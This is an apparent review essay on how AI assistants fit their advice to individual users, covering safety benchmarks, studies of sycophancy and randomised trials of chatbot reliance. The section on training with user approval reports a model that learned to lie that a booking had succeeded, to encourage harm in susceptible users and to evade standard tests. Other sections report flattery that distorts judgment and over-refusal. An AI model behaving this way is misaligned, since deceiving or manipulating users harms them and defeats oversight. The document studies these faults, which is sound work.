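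But the scoring rule may explain part of the rise. Because a conversation receives the rating of its worst reply, a longer one has more chances to count as high-risk. Suppose each reply has a 3% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others. A conversation with five replies then has a 14% chance of containing at least one high-risk reply, and one with ten replies has a 26% chance. The researchers list longer conversations and less frequent refusals by newer models among the possible causes. Comparing the models reply by reply would help separate these explanations.

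### Assistants that have the facts and don't use them

Giving an assistant the relevant facts helps only if it uses them. Kim and colleagues tested this in *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), using a benchmark called U-SafeBench. They define a response as unsafe for a specific user if it fulfils a request and is safe for the general population but dangerous for a particular group. For example, many people could safely learn what dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem is dangerous, but someone with depression might use the answer to attempt suicide. They define a model as having user-specific safety if it recognises such cases and refuses.

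The test used 157 user profiles, each describing a medical condition or a criminal record. It paired them with 1,507 requests that were harmful given the user's profile and 429 that were harmless. The model received each request together with the profile. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then classified whether the response was a refusal, and its labels matched those of human judges in 92 of 100 cases.

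The 18 models refused an average of 18.6% of the harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most, at 63.8%, while GPT-4o-mini refused only 7.4%. On average, the models refused 43% of harmful requests when answering a question but only 10% when acting for the user, for instance by buying beer for someone with an alcohol use disorder. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

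Some models did better when the researchers asked them first to list what they should avoid telling the user, then to answer using that list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate rose to 83.5%, and it also fulfilled more of the harmless requests. But the average across the 15 models tested this way rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%.

Low scores on this benchmark are hard to interpret because it counts only refusal as safe. One of the requests it labels harmful comes from a person with depression who wants to buy the ingredients for a margarita. Few people would want a shop assistant, human or artificial, to refuse this sale to every customer diagnosed with depression. Yet a model that fulfils the request fails the test, just like one that tells a suicidal person how many pills to take. The benchmark shows that models rarely change their behaviour when they see a user's profile, but it overstates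 how often they should.

*CURATE* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) used a more lenient standard. In its test, a user mentions a serious constraint, such as a severe allergy, asks some trivia questions, and then asks enthusiastically about an activity that the constraint makes dangerous. The model passes if it acknowledges the constraint and takes proper account of it, even if it doesn't advise against the activity. The researchers tested ten models on 337 cases in each of five scenarios.

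The average pass rate fell from 75.1% when only the user was involved to 43.2% when the user also mentioned three companions who loved the dangerous activity. In effect, the models often put the companions' tastes ahead of the user's safety. They did much better when the companions had unrelated preferences, so the conflict mattered more than the extra text.

The researchers then tested simple instructions in a scenario with two such companions. Without these instructions, six of the models passed 47.8% of cases on average. Telling the models to be helpful and harmless raised this only to 51.5%, while a sentence asking them to consider the user's personal risks, sensitivities and constraints raised it to 94.6%. The models could therefore give suitable advice but often didn't do so by default.

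This result supports the product-quality view, because a company could easily add such a sentence to its system prompt. But the test was easy, since every conversation contained one obvious danger and the model had instructions to look for it. Real histories contain hundreds of facts, most of them irrelevant to the question. The judge, Llama 3.1 405B, also had the highest pass rate, 88.4%, and may have favoured its own answers.

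Companies have since replaced nearly all the models in these two benchmarks, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. The underlying problem may have outlasted those models. In most of the high-risk cases that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied, the user had already told ChatGPT the relevant fact, sometimes earlier in the same conversation. ChatGPT adapted its tone and content to the user but didn't add a warning or a referral.

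### Advice for a type of person

An assistant can also infer too much from a fact about its user. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested how advice changes when users say they are autistic. They took 12 common stereotypes about autistic people, such as being introverted or uninterested in romance, and prepared 120 everyday dilemmas for each. In one, a tired user asks whether to accept colleagues' invitation to go out for drinks or politely decline.

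Six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, answered each dilemma ten times when told that the user was autistic and ten times when not told. They also answered versions in which the user claimed the stereotypical trait or its opposite, so the researchers could check that each dilemma was sensitive to the stereotype. The models gave about 345,000 answers in total.

Claude 3.5 Haiku advised users to decline social invitations 74.4% of the time if they had said they were autistic and 15.5% of the time if they had not. Across the six models, disclosure made this advice about 2.4 times as likely. Most of the models also became more likely to advise against going on a date, trying something new or confronting someone. Disclosure significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype.

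The researchers summarise the effect of disclosure as

|*P*ₐ − *P*ₙ| / max(*P*ₐ, *P*ₙ)

where *P*ₐ is how often a model recommends an option after disclosure and *P*ₙ is how often it does so without disclosure. For Claude 3.5 Haiku and social invitations, this is (74.4 − 15.5) / 74.4 = 0.79. But a change from 1% to 2% has the same value, 0.5, as a change from 40% to 80%, so the raw percentages are a better guide to how many users would receive different advice.

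Different advice is not necessarily worse. Some autistic people find social events exhausting, and some disclose their autism because they want an assistant to take it into account. When the researchers showed examples to 11 autistic adults, some found the cautious advice affirming, while others called it infantilising and worried that it would discourage people from meeting their social needs. One said the advice "reads like neurotypical advice for autistics".

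Stereotypes also don't fully explain the changes. If the models had assumed that autistic users were introverted, disclosing autism should have changed their answers most on the dilemmas where claiming to be introverted had a large effect. But the average correlation between the two effects across all the stereotypes was only 0.01 to 0.33, depending on the model. The tests also forced the models to choose between two options, whereas an assistant in ordinary use could ask whether the user enjoys going out with these colleagues.

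U-SafeBench rewards a model for withholding things from people because of a diagnosis, and this study shows how that can go wrong. A severe peanut allergy makes peanuts dangerous for anyone who has it, but an autistic person may or may not want to go for drinks. An assistant that assumes the answer has fitted its advice to a group. The result is still a mismatch, which the user may find harder to notice because the advice seems personal.

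### Training on users' approval

A developer could try to learn what each person wants from their reactions, such as a thumbs up or a thumbs down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how this could go wrong, before most assistants remembered their users. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play its users and react to its answers. They trained the model on these reactions and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

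In their booking scenario, the assistant tries to book a trip, but the tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In a scenario resembling therapy, users wanted encouragement for things like drug use or violence, and the model learned to give it. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training.

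Most people would not reward such answers, so the researchers repeated the therapy scenario with only 2% of users rewarding them. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. It told them apart by their background descriptions, which portrayed the susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The researchers report that the effect persisted when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

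An example shows why training has this effect. Suppose that 98% of users approve only of responsible answers and 2% approve only of harmful ones. A model that always answers responsibly wins approval 98% of the time. A model that can tell the groups apart and gives each the answers it prefers wins approval every time. The gain is only two percentage points, but nothing in the training opposes it, because the harm to the 2% isn't counted.

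Siththaranjan and colleagues found that training on pooled ratings can produce a model that neglects a minority's preferences when the data doesn't record how raters differ. Here the model had information about how users differed, and it learned in training to identify and exploit the minority.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to detect this result. A random sample of 50 users has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including nobody from the susceptible 2%, and most standard test questions include no user background. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as it had before training. Bogen describes this gap in safety testing.

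The remedies worked only in part. Adding conventional safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false reports of successful bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family also learned harmful behaviour when trained on user feedback.

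The users were simulated, and the researchers had instructed them to reward bad answers. They concede that one of their scenarios, in which users enjoy a harmful action and then rate the assistant highly, is unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do when a few susceptible users reward harm consistently and the model can recognise them, but not how many such users exist or whether a company that combined their ratings with other signals would get the same result. ChatGPT became more flattering after an update to GPT-4o in 2025, but that fault was milder and affected users in general.

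### What a profile does to an answer

Today's assistants mostly personalise without retraining. When someone asks a question, the system gives the model a summary of that person or passages from their earlier conversations. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how this changes the answers of 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

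They built 3,000 test cases. Each had a profile covering ten attributes, such as age, profession, health and preferences. Each also had invented past conversations that were related to the question but did not help answer it. The models answered with no personal information, with the profile, with up to three passages from the past conversations, or with both the profile and the passages.

The researchers looked for three side effects:

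- Irrelevant personalisation means bringing the user's details into an answer that doesn't need them, such as the solution to a maths problem. A judge model scored answers from 0 to 100, with 100 for no needless references.
- Preference narrowing means leaving out options that would have been useful to the user. The researchers combined 50 personas with 100 requests for advice, listed the useful options for each pair, and measured the percentage that the model mentioned.
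- Sycophantic bias means moving towards what the user already thinks. A judge model compared each answer with a general one, and a higher score meant less movement.

Averaged over the 13 models, the scores were:

| Information about the user | No irrelevant personalisation | Useful options mentioned | Resistance to sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 81 | 87 |
| Past conversations | 95 | 55 | 67 |
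| Profile | 51 | 43 | 31 |
| Both | 54 | 40 | 25 |

A profile worsened results more than past conversations did on every measure. The models also varied widely. With only a profile, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97 for avoiding irrelevant personalisation and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12. Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to sycophancy fell from 55 to 1, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell from nearly 100 to 65. These differences suggest that the problem depends partly on choices developers make and could change.

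The researchers also estimated how profiles and past conversations combine to affect sycophancy. On the judge's original scale of 1 to 5, a profile lowered the score by an average of 2.08 and past conversations lowered it by 0.56. Together they lowered it by 2.31, less than the 2.64 expected from adding the two effects. For GPT-5.4-mini, however, the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects, and resistance fell from nearly 100 to 20. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work by Jain and colleagues, based on a study of people, in which the context of an interaction often made models more sycophantic.

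To check what was causing the bias, they reversed which side each user favoured in the profiles. The models' answers reversed too in 94.8% of cases, so the models were responding to the users' stated preferences, not merely to the presence of personal information.

Some of this change might be welcome. In *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, Tolety, Mika and colleagues ask whether agreeing with a user is sycophantic when the question has no true answer. They argue that training for users' satisfaction will almost inevitably produce sycophancy, though they present no experiment. They also accept that flattery is hard to distinguish from helpful adaptation on subjective questions. A user who prefers trains to planes presumably wants travel suggestions that reflect this, but the preference should not change an answer about which is safer.

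Wang and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty by using questions that a model can answer without knowing the user. They also used stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing cases where readers had decided that the poster did. One Gemini 2.5 model wrongly sided with the user 67.5% of the time when it had no user profile, and more often when it had one. The 67.5% rate shows that the model was flattering by default, so removing personalisation would not have stopped the flattery.

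The narrowing result is similarly ambiguous. If ten options would be useful to someone and a tailored answer gives the best four, it scores 40 on this measure, although many people would prefer it to a list of ten. The useful options the models left out also varied with the user's gender, age and physical health, which is more worrying. As with the Pell Grant, users are unlikely to notice the omission.

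Human checks of the scores were limited. Six people reviewed 102 records and agreed with the judge about 85–90% of the time, but they were assessing the judge's existing scores and explanations, which makes agreement easier than scoring the answers independently. Their ratings of the answers' usefulness did not fall in proportion to the measured changes. The profiles had all ten attributes filled in, whereas a real assistant often has only fragments. The researchers call the benchmark a stress test, and its figures don't measure how often such faults occur in daily use.

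A simple remedy was having the model first consider whether it needed the personal information. With both kinds of information present, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant personalisation from 16 to 91. It helped far less with the other two problems. GPT-5.4-mini went from mentioning 39% of the useful options to 45%, compared with 87% when it knew nothing about the user. Gemini 2.5 Flash's resistance to sycophancy rose from 15 to 34, compared with nearly 100 when it knew nothing about the user. The easiest fault to fix was therefore the one users can see for themselves, an awkward mention of their job or health. A product team that relied on complaints would probably fix that fault and leave the other two.

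### Too loose a fit and too close a fit

*Safe for Whom?* and the four-country study both show misfit, since general advice became unsafe when the judge took the user's circumstances into account. U-SafeBench and CURATe also show misfit, but there the assistant had the necessary facts and did not act on them. Too close a fit explains the targeted encouragement that Williams and colleagues produced and the sycophancy that Wang and colleagues measured, because the model gave people what they would approve of or already believed. The autism study is about tailoring, but it also shows misfit, because the advice matched a type of person better than the individual. The same may be true of much of the narrowing.

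The unsafe answers and the sycophancy involve different information about the user. Knowing about an ulcer or an allergy would have made many of the unsafe answers safer, while the reversed profiles show that users' preferences caused the sycophancy. An assistant could therefore use medical and financial constraints whenever they are relevant, and ignore the user's opinions when the question is about facts. None of these experiments tested that combination. It would not be a complete solution, because a system trained on approval could use the same facts that show someone needs protection, such as loneliness or depression, to find its most susceptible users.

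## Randomised trials of AI advice and companionship

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to different assistants, or to no assistant, so that the groups are alike on average in everything else. If the groups then behave differently, the assistant is the likely cause. A trial that compares only a flattering assistant with a critical one shows how their effects differ, but not whether people would have done better with no assistant.

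### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether a flattering chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already favour. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. The set came from earlier research, so they could not pick decisions that seemed likely to produce a particular result. Some decisions had correct answers, such as estimating a tax bill, while others depended on what people wanted, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Many of the decisions involved real money.

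Participants first said which way they were leaning. They made some of their final choices immediately and others after talking for about three minutes to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The baseline chatbot had instructions to be friendly and concise. A more sycophantic version had one extra sentence telling it to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. Every participant made three or four decisions under each of these three conditions.

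Even the baseline chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Another language model counted these considerations, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of human assistants.

The main outcome was the gap between the average choices of people leaning towards the higher option and people leaning towards the lower one. Effects were measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's choices normally vary. The baseline chatbot lowered the first group's average (β₁ = −0.113) and raised the second group's (β₂ = 0.103), so the gap narrowed by 0.216 (β₁ − β₂ = −0.216).

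| | No chatbot | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerations that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups' choices (standard deviations) | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Sycophancy did have an effect, since the extra sentence removed most of the convergence. But even the more sycophantic chatbot did not push the groups further apart than they were with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think this is because the chatbots also supplied useful information. More than a third of the baseline chatbot's considerations opposed the user's leaning, and people may have given these more weight because they hadn't already thought of them. On decisions with correct answers, people who had talked to the baseline chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller.

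Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% had predicted the opposite, that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices apart. Only 10.0% predicted a convergence at least as large as the observed 0.13 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann used this smaller estimate for the comparison because they had told the experts that yes-or-no decisions would be scored by how confident people were in their answer. The survey makes it hard to argue that Conlon and Schwardmann chose decisions in which nobody would have expected harm.

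The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 decisions, although the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. Among the other five, the only increase in the gap that came close to statistical significance was for the price people would pay for two bags of coffee.

For everyday decisions, this is evidence against the safety view's first claim, that the mismatch causes harm. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot helped people when there was no correct answer. Someone who meant to give away most of the $3 and gave less after the conversation may have learned something or drifted from their own values. Participants felt more certain of their choices after using the baseline chatbot, but the more sycophantic version raised certainty further while apparently reducing errors less, so certainty is a poor sign that advice has helped. Advice from a single source could also make people's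 choices more alike when they had good reasons to differ, as with the three users in the earlier example, who each moved towards the same default.

### Supply of and demand for flattery

To see whether companies sell chatbots more flattering than the baseline, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more supporting than opposing considerations, but about 65% were less sycophantic than the baseline. Sycophancy rose slightly among models released since 2024, though this could easily be due to chance. Even if the trend is real, models would take about ten years to match the more sycophantic chatbot.

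The researchers rated only first replies, and the models had no information about the user beyond the message. Wang and colleagues found that giving models a profile of the user makes them much more sycophantic. An assistant that remembers its users could therefore flatter them more than the researchers measured, even with the same underlying model.

Participants did not prefer extra flattery. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the baseline. They could also ask for the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation, and the researchers honoured this choice for a random 1% of participants. People chose the same chatbot about 65% of the time. The extra flattery lowered this rate by 1.5 percentage points, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

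These results suggest that customers do not reward companies for making assistants more flattering, but would barely punish them for it either. Participants were 5.6 points more likely to keep GPT-5.2 than the older GPT-4o, so a company that released a better model and made it more flattering at the same time might still raise that likelihood by about four points. The trial also did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than the baseline, so people may dislike additional flattery and still prefer the current amount to less.

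People were less keen to use the chatbot for moral decisions, where its advice was most likely to mislead them, than for complex decisions or those with correct answers. The baseline chatbot made choices converge more among people who used AI at least weekly than among other participants.

### Advice about personal conflicts

In a quarrel with a friend, unlike with a tax bill, people want to think well of how they behaved. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such conflicts with 2,405 people in the United States.

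In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose readers had blamed the person who posted it. They then read a reply that either endorsed this person's behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that took one of these two positions. All participants then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The differences between the flattering and critical versions, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

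| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, repeated (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Their own dispute (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The advice also changed what people wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

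Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment for the 2026 paper, using the same disputes and telling some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants trusted the reply more, but flattery affected them no more than it affected participants who thought it came from an AI. Labelling advice as AI-generated would therefore apparently do little to protect people from flattery. The repeat strengthens the original result, although it is not an independent replication.

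Participants also preferred the assistant that flattered them. They rated its answers 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. In an earlier preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants described the assistant as objective about equally often whether it had endorsed or criticised them.

The wording may help explain this. A Stanford news article on the research (2026) describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called his actions "unconventional" and attributed them to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. It rarely told users outright that they were right. People can't reject a bad default if they mistake it for impartial advice, so this is evidence against the product-quality view's assumption that users will notice the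 problem.

### Why the two studies point in different directions

The most important difference is the comparison group. Cheng and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The study had no group that discussed their conflict with an ordinary assistant, or that thought about it without one.

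In the experiment on people's own disputes, the flattered group's belief that they were right averaged about 5.2 and the criticised group's about 4.2. The experiment had no group that talked to no assistant, so the difference could have come from flattery strengthening the belief, criticism weakening it, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral comparison and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

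The flattering version was realistic in that it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. In a separate test, 11 models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The critical version was less like what people would otherwise use.

The studies also involved different kinds of decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral decisions and others, but the moral ones they tested mostly involved small sums, strangers and hypothetical policies, and participants had not yet done anything they might need to defend. A personal conflict, unlike a decision about how much to invest, also involves another person, and the assistant gets only the user's account. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention that other person or consider their point of view.

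The outcomes are also hard to compare because Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices, while Cheng and colleagues mainly recorded intentions and beliefs. Being less willing to apologise is harmful only if an apology was due. Reddit readers had judged whether one was due in the imagined disputes. For participants' own disputes, the researchers deliberately looked for ambiguous situations and had no account from the other person, so some of these participants may have been right not to apologise.

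The preferences are easier to reconcile. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation, and most people would prefer approval. In Conlon and Schwardmann's trial, people slightly preferred moderate flattery to heavy flattery. Both results would follow if satisfaction rises as an assistant becomes more supportive, then levels off or falls near the level of support that companies already provide. Neither trial tested the full range of support.

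A trial of political attitudes by Rathje and colleagues fits this explanation. As Conlon and Schwardmann describe it, standard models did not change attitudes to four divisive issues, but versions made explicitly sycophantic or critical sometimes did. A better test of personal advice would add two groups to the experiment on people's own conflicts, one with an ordinary assistant and one with no assistant, then ask both sides of each conflict weeks later how things had turned out.

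Both studies suggest that an assistant's arguments influence people more than its warmth does. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattering language did. Cheng and colleagues made some replies sound like a close friend's, but this didn't change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. If a company removed compliments but left the one-sided arguments, it would fix what irritates users but probably leave most of the effect on their judgment.

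### Four weeks of ChatGPT

These experiments involved short conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) reports a four-week study of overreliance. The 981 participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

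By the end, participants were very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less. This is the trial's most worrying result, but it is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but they could not adjust for everything that happened afterwards. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more.

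The randomised comparisons gave less reason to worry that an expressive assistant makes people dependent. People talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. But for a given amount of use, its users scored 0.11 points lower than text users on a dependence scale from 1 to 5, and users of the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower than text users.

Adjusting for the amount of use leaves out part of the voice's effect, because the voice led people to spend more time talking, and longer use went with greater dependence. A company deciding whether to release the voice would need to know the total effect. The differences were also small, and most participants started near the bottom of the scale, with an average score of 1.45 after the first week.

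A colder manner was not reliably safer. Among the people who talked longest, those who used the neutral voice socialised less and showed more signs of compulsive use than those who used text. The neutral voice also failed to offer support more often than the engaging one. Its instructions made it more professional, which some users would prefer, but that might not be what a lonely person needs.

### Liking an assistant, wanting more of it and benefiting from it

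The product-quality view assumes that people keep using what serves them well. Psychologists distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (being driven to seek more). A smoker, for example, can want a cigarette but barely enjoy it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured liking, wanting and wellbeing separately in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

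The researchers varied how strongly an assistant sought a relationship with its user, for instance by joking, claiming to have feelings or sharing personal details about itself. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents this trait inside a model. As the model, Llama 3.1 70B, processed a conversation, they changed its internal state *h* to

*h* + λ*v*

where *v* is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. Positive values make it friendlier and negative values make it more formal and distant. They created five versions with λ between −1 and 1, much as a drug trial tests several doses.

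In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional topics or British politics, and to use an assistant with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence.

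The table compares people who had relationship-seeking versions with those who had relationship-avoiding ones. The first five rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was, whole month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
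| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

Over time, people came to like the friendlier versions less and the more distant ones more. Yet those with friendlier versions remained sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in AI companionship afterwards. A single conversation with a friendly version had no such effect on people's intentions a month later. The friendlier versions did not improve wellbeing, and although they lifted people's mood right after a conversation, this benefit shrank over the weeks.

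Kirk and colleagues also found that wanting rose while liking fell for 23% of individual participants, which they interpret as a sign that dependency was forming. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version, one more showed this pattern than with a relationship-avoiding version, a difference of about four percentage points. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, the figure was one in 11. These are small changes in people's ratings over a month, and they fall far short of a diagnosis of addiction.

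As a test of behaviour, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their assistant at the end of the trial, and 44% did. Moderately friendly versions received the most goodbyes, but on average participants were no more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking versions than to relationship-avoiding ones. Of the participants who said goodbye to the most distant version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, about five times the share for any other version.

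The moderate dose, λ = 0.5, produced the most engagement and attachment, while higher doses put people off. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about 0.28, and scores had risen by almost one point a year on a scale from 1 to 10. Conlon and Schwardmann found no comparable rise in one-sided arguments since 2024, so assistants may be getting friendlier without becoming more biased towards what users already think. A company that simply followed users' tastes would avoid extremes but settle close to the dose that creates the most attachment.

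Personalisation mattered less than one might expect from Bogen's argument. Participants clearly noticed when the assistant remembered them, but memory had almost no effect on how much they liked it, how attached they became or how they felt after a month. It did make them see the assistant as slightly more like a friend. Bogen has in mind an assistant that holds years of emails and medical questions, and twenty short conversations provide little evidence about how hard such an assistant would be to leave.

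The two four-week trials had different results for personal conversations. In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics raised reliance on the assistant by 8.6 points compared with politics. Fang and colleagues found that personal topics slightly reduced emotional dependence compared with topics people chose themselves. Different definitions could explain this, because Kirk and colleagues counted acting on the assistant's advice as reliance, and people can easily act on advice about a family problem but seldom on a discussion of tax policy. In both trials, people who discussed personal matters ended the month slightly worse off than the comparison group on one measure of wellbeing, which was loneliness in one trial and emotional health in the other.

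### From weeks to years

A month-long trial can show that a first impression misleads, but not how a habit develops in the long run. In the British trial, sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions. At that rate, someone who began at 50 would reach the maximum of 100 in six months, so the rise must slow at some point. Much of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their assistant. The data fit both an attachment that deepens for years and one that had nearly stopped growing by the end of the trial.

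The friendly versions' advantage in engagement shrank by about 0.36 points per session, which is encouraging but subject to the same uncertainty. If this trend continued, the remaining four points would disappear after about 11 more sessions, and people might then prefer the more distant versions. But a developer that trains on ratings of single conversations would have chosen the friendly version long before then. Such ratings don't capture the change in taste, which supports Anderson and colleagues' proposal to ask users again days or weeks later.

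Trials of this kind cannot measure other long-term effects. Participants talked to an assistant for a few minutes a day because researchers had asked them to. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of human influence in which friends, employers and institutions also change how they use AI. A trial that assigns assistants to scattered individuals holds those surroundings fixed, so it can show a direct effect on a user but not how a society adapts.

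The trials also give only limited evidence on whether users would reject bad defaults. Theorems about competition assume that people choose the assistant whose advice helps them most. Participants in these trials mildly disliked extra flattery, but they failed to recognise one-sided advice and wanted more contact with assistants that did nothing for their wellbeing. However, none of them could switch to a rival as a customer can. Conlon and Schwardmann came closest to offering that choice by letting people request another chatbot for a later conversation, while Cheng and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues relied on what people said they would do.

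A more direct test would let people switch freely between assistants with different defaults for a year. If they moved towards the less flattering ones after a few weeks and ended up better off, that would strongly support the product-quality view. If they stayed with an assistant that a separate randomised comparison had shown to be worse for them, the case for that view would be much weaker.

Even a long trial could miss rare harms. Suppose an assistant seriously damages the emotional health of one user in a thousand, lowering it by two standard deviations. A trial with 2,000 users would include about two such people, and the average would fall by only 0.002 standard deviations. The British trial could not rule out an average effect 25 times as large. Yet at the same rate, 900,000 of the 900 million people who used ChatGPT every week by February 2026 would be seriously harmed. Finding cases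 that rare requires records of far more conversations than any trial can collect.

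## Records of real conversations

The companies that run assistants already hold records of real conversations. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. They looked for situational disempowerment, the distortion of a user's beliefs, judgments or actions.

The researchers could read what the user and the assistant wrote in a log, but they could seldom tell what the user valued or did next. They therefore mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation could disempower the user. They compare the assistant to a doctor, who has the potential to disempower a patient because the doctor controls access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands an illness. Whether the patient is disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their own best interest.

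### How the researchers found and counted cases

Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of distortion potential. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the distortion had occurred, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. Finally, software grouped and summarised similar cases so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private conversations.

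| Distortion | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusional belief | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

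Signs of actual distortion can outnumber severe cases because they are counted in moderate cases too. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in about 720 conversations, roughly a tenth of those with moderate or severe potential for it. Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as minimums, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

The second model also rated four "amplifying factors", which might make disempowerment more likely. The most common was vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, which was severe in about 1 in 300 conversations. The others were attachment to Claude (1 in 1,200), dependence on it for daily life (1 in 2,500) and treating it as an authority above oneself (1 in 3,900). Distortion was generally more common where these factors were more severe. But the same model rated both from the same text, so a conversation that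 seemed alarming overall may have received high ratings for everything.

Rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential (about 9.5% in a chart in Anthropic's summary of the study). The rate was about 5% for health and under 1% for software development, which accounted for around 40% of all conversations. The overall rate depends heavily on what people use an assistant for. If half of a companion app's conversations were about relationships, at least 4% of its conversations would have moderate or severe potential, even if it behaved exactly like Claude.

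The researchers checked the model's ratings against one person's ratings of 50 conversations. The two ratings were the same for 74% of the conversations and within one level of each other for 96%. In a separate check, the screening step discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential.

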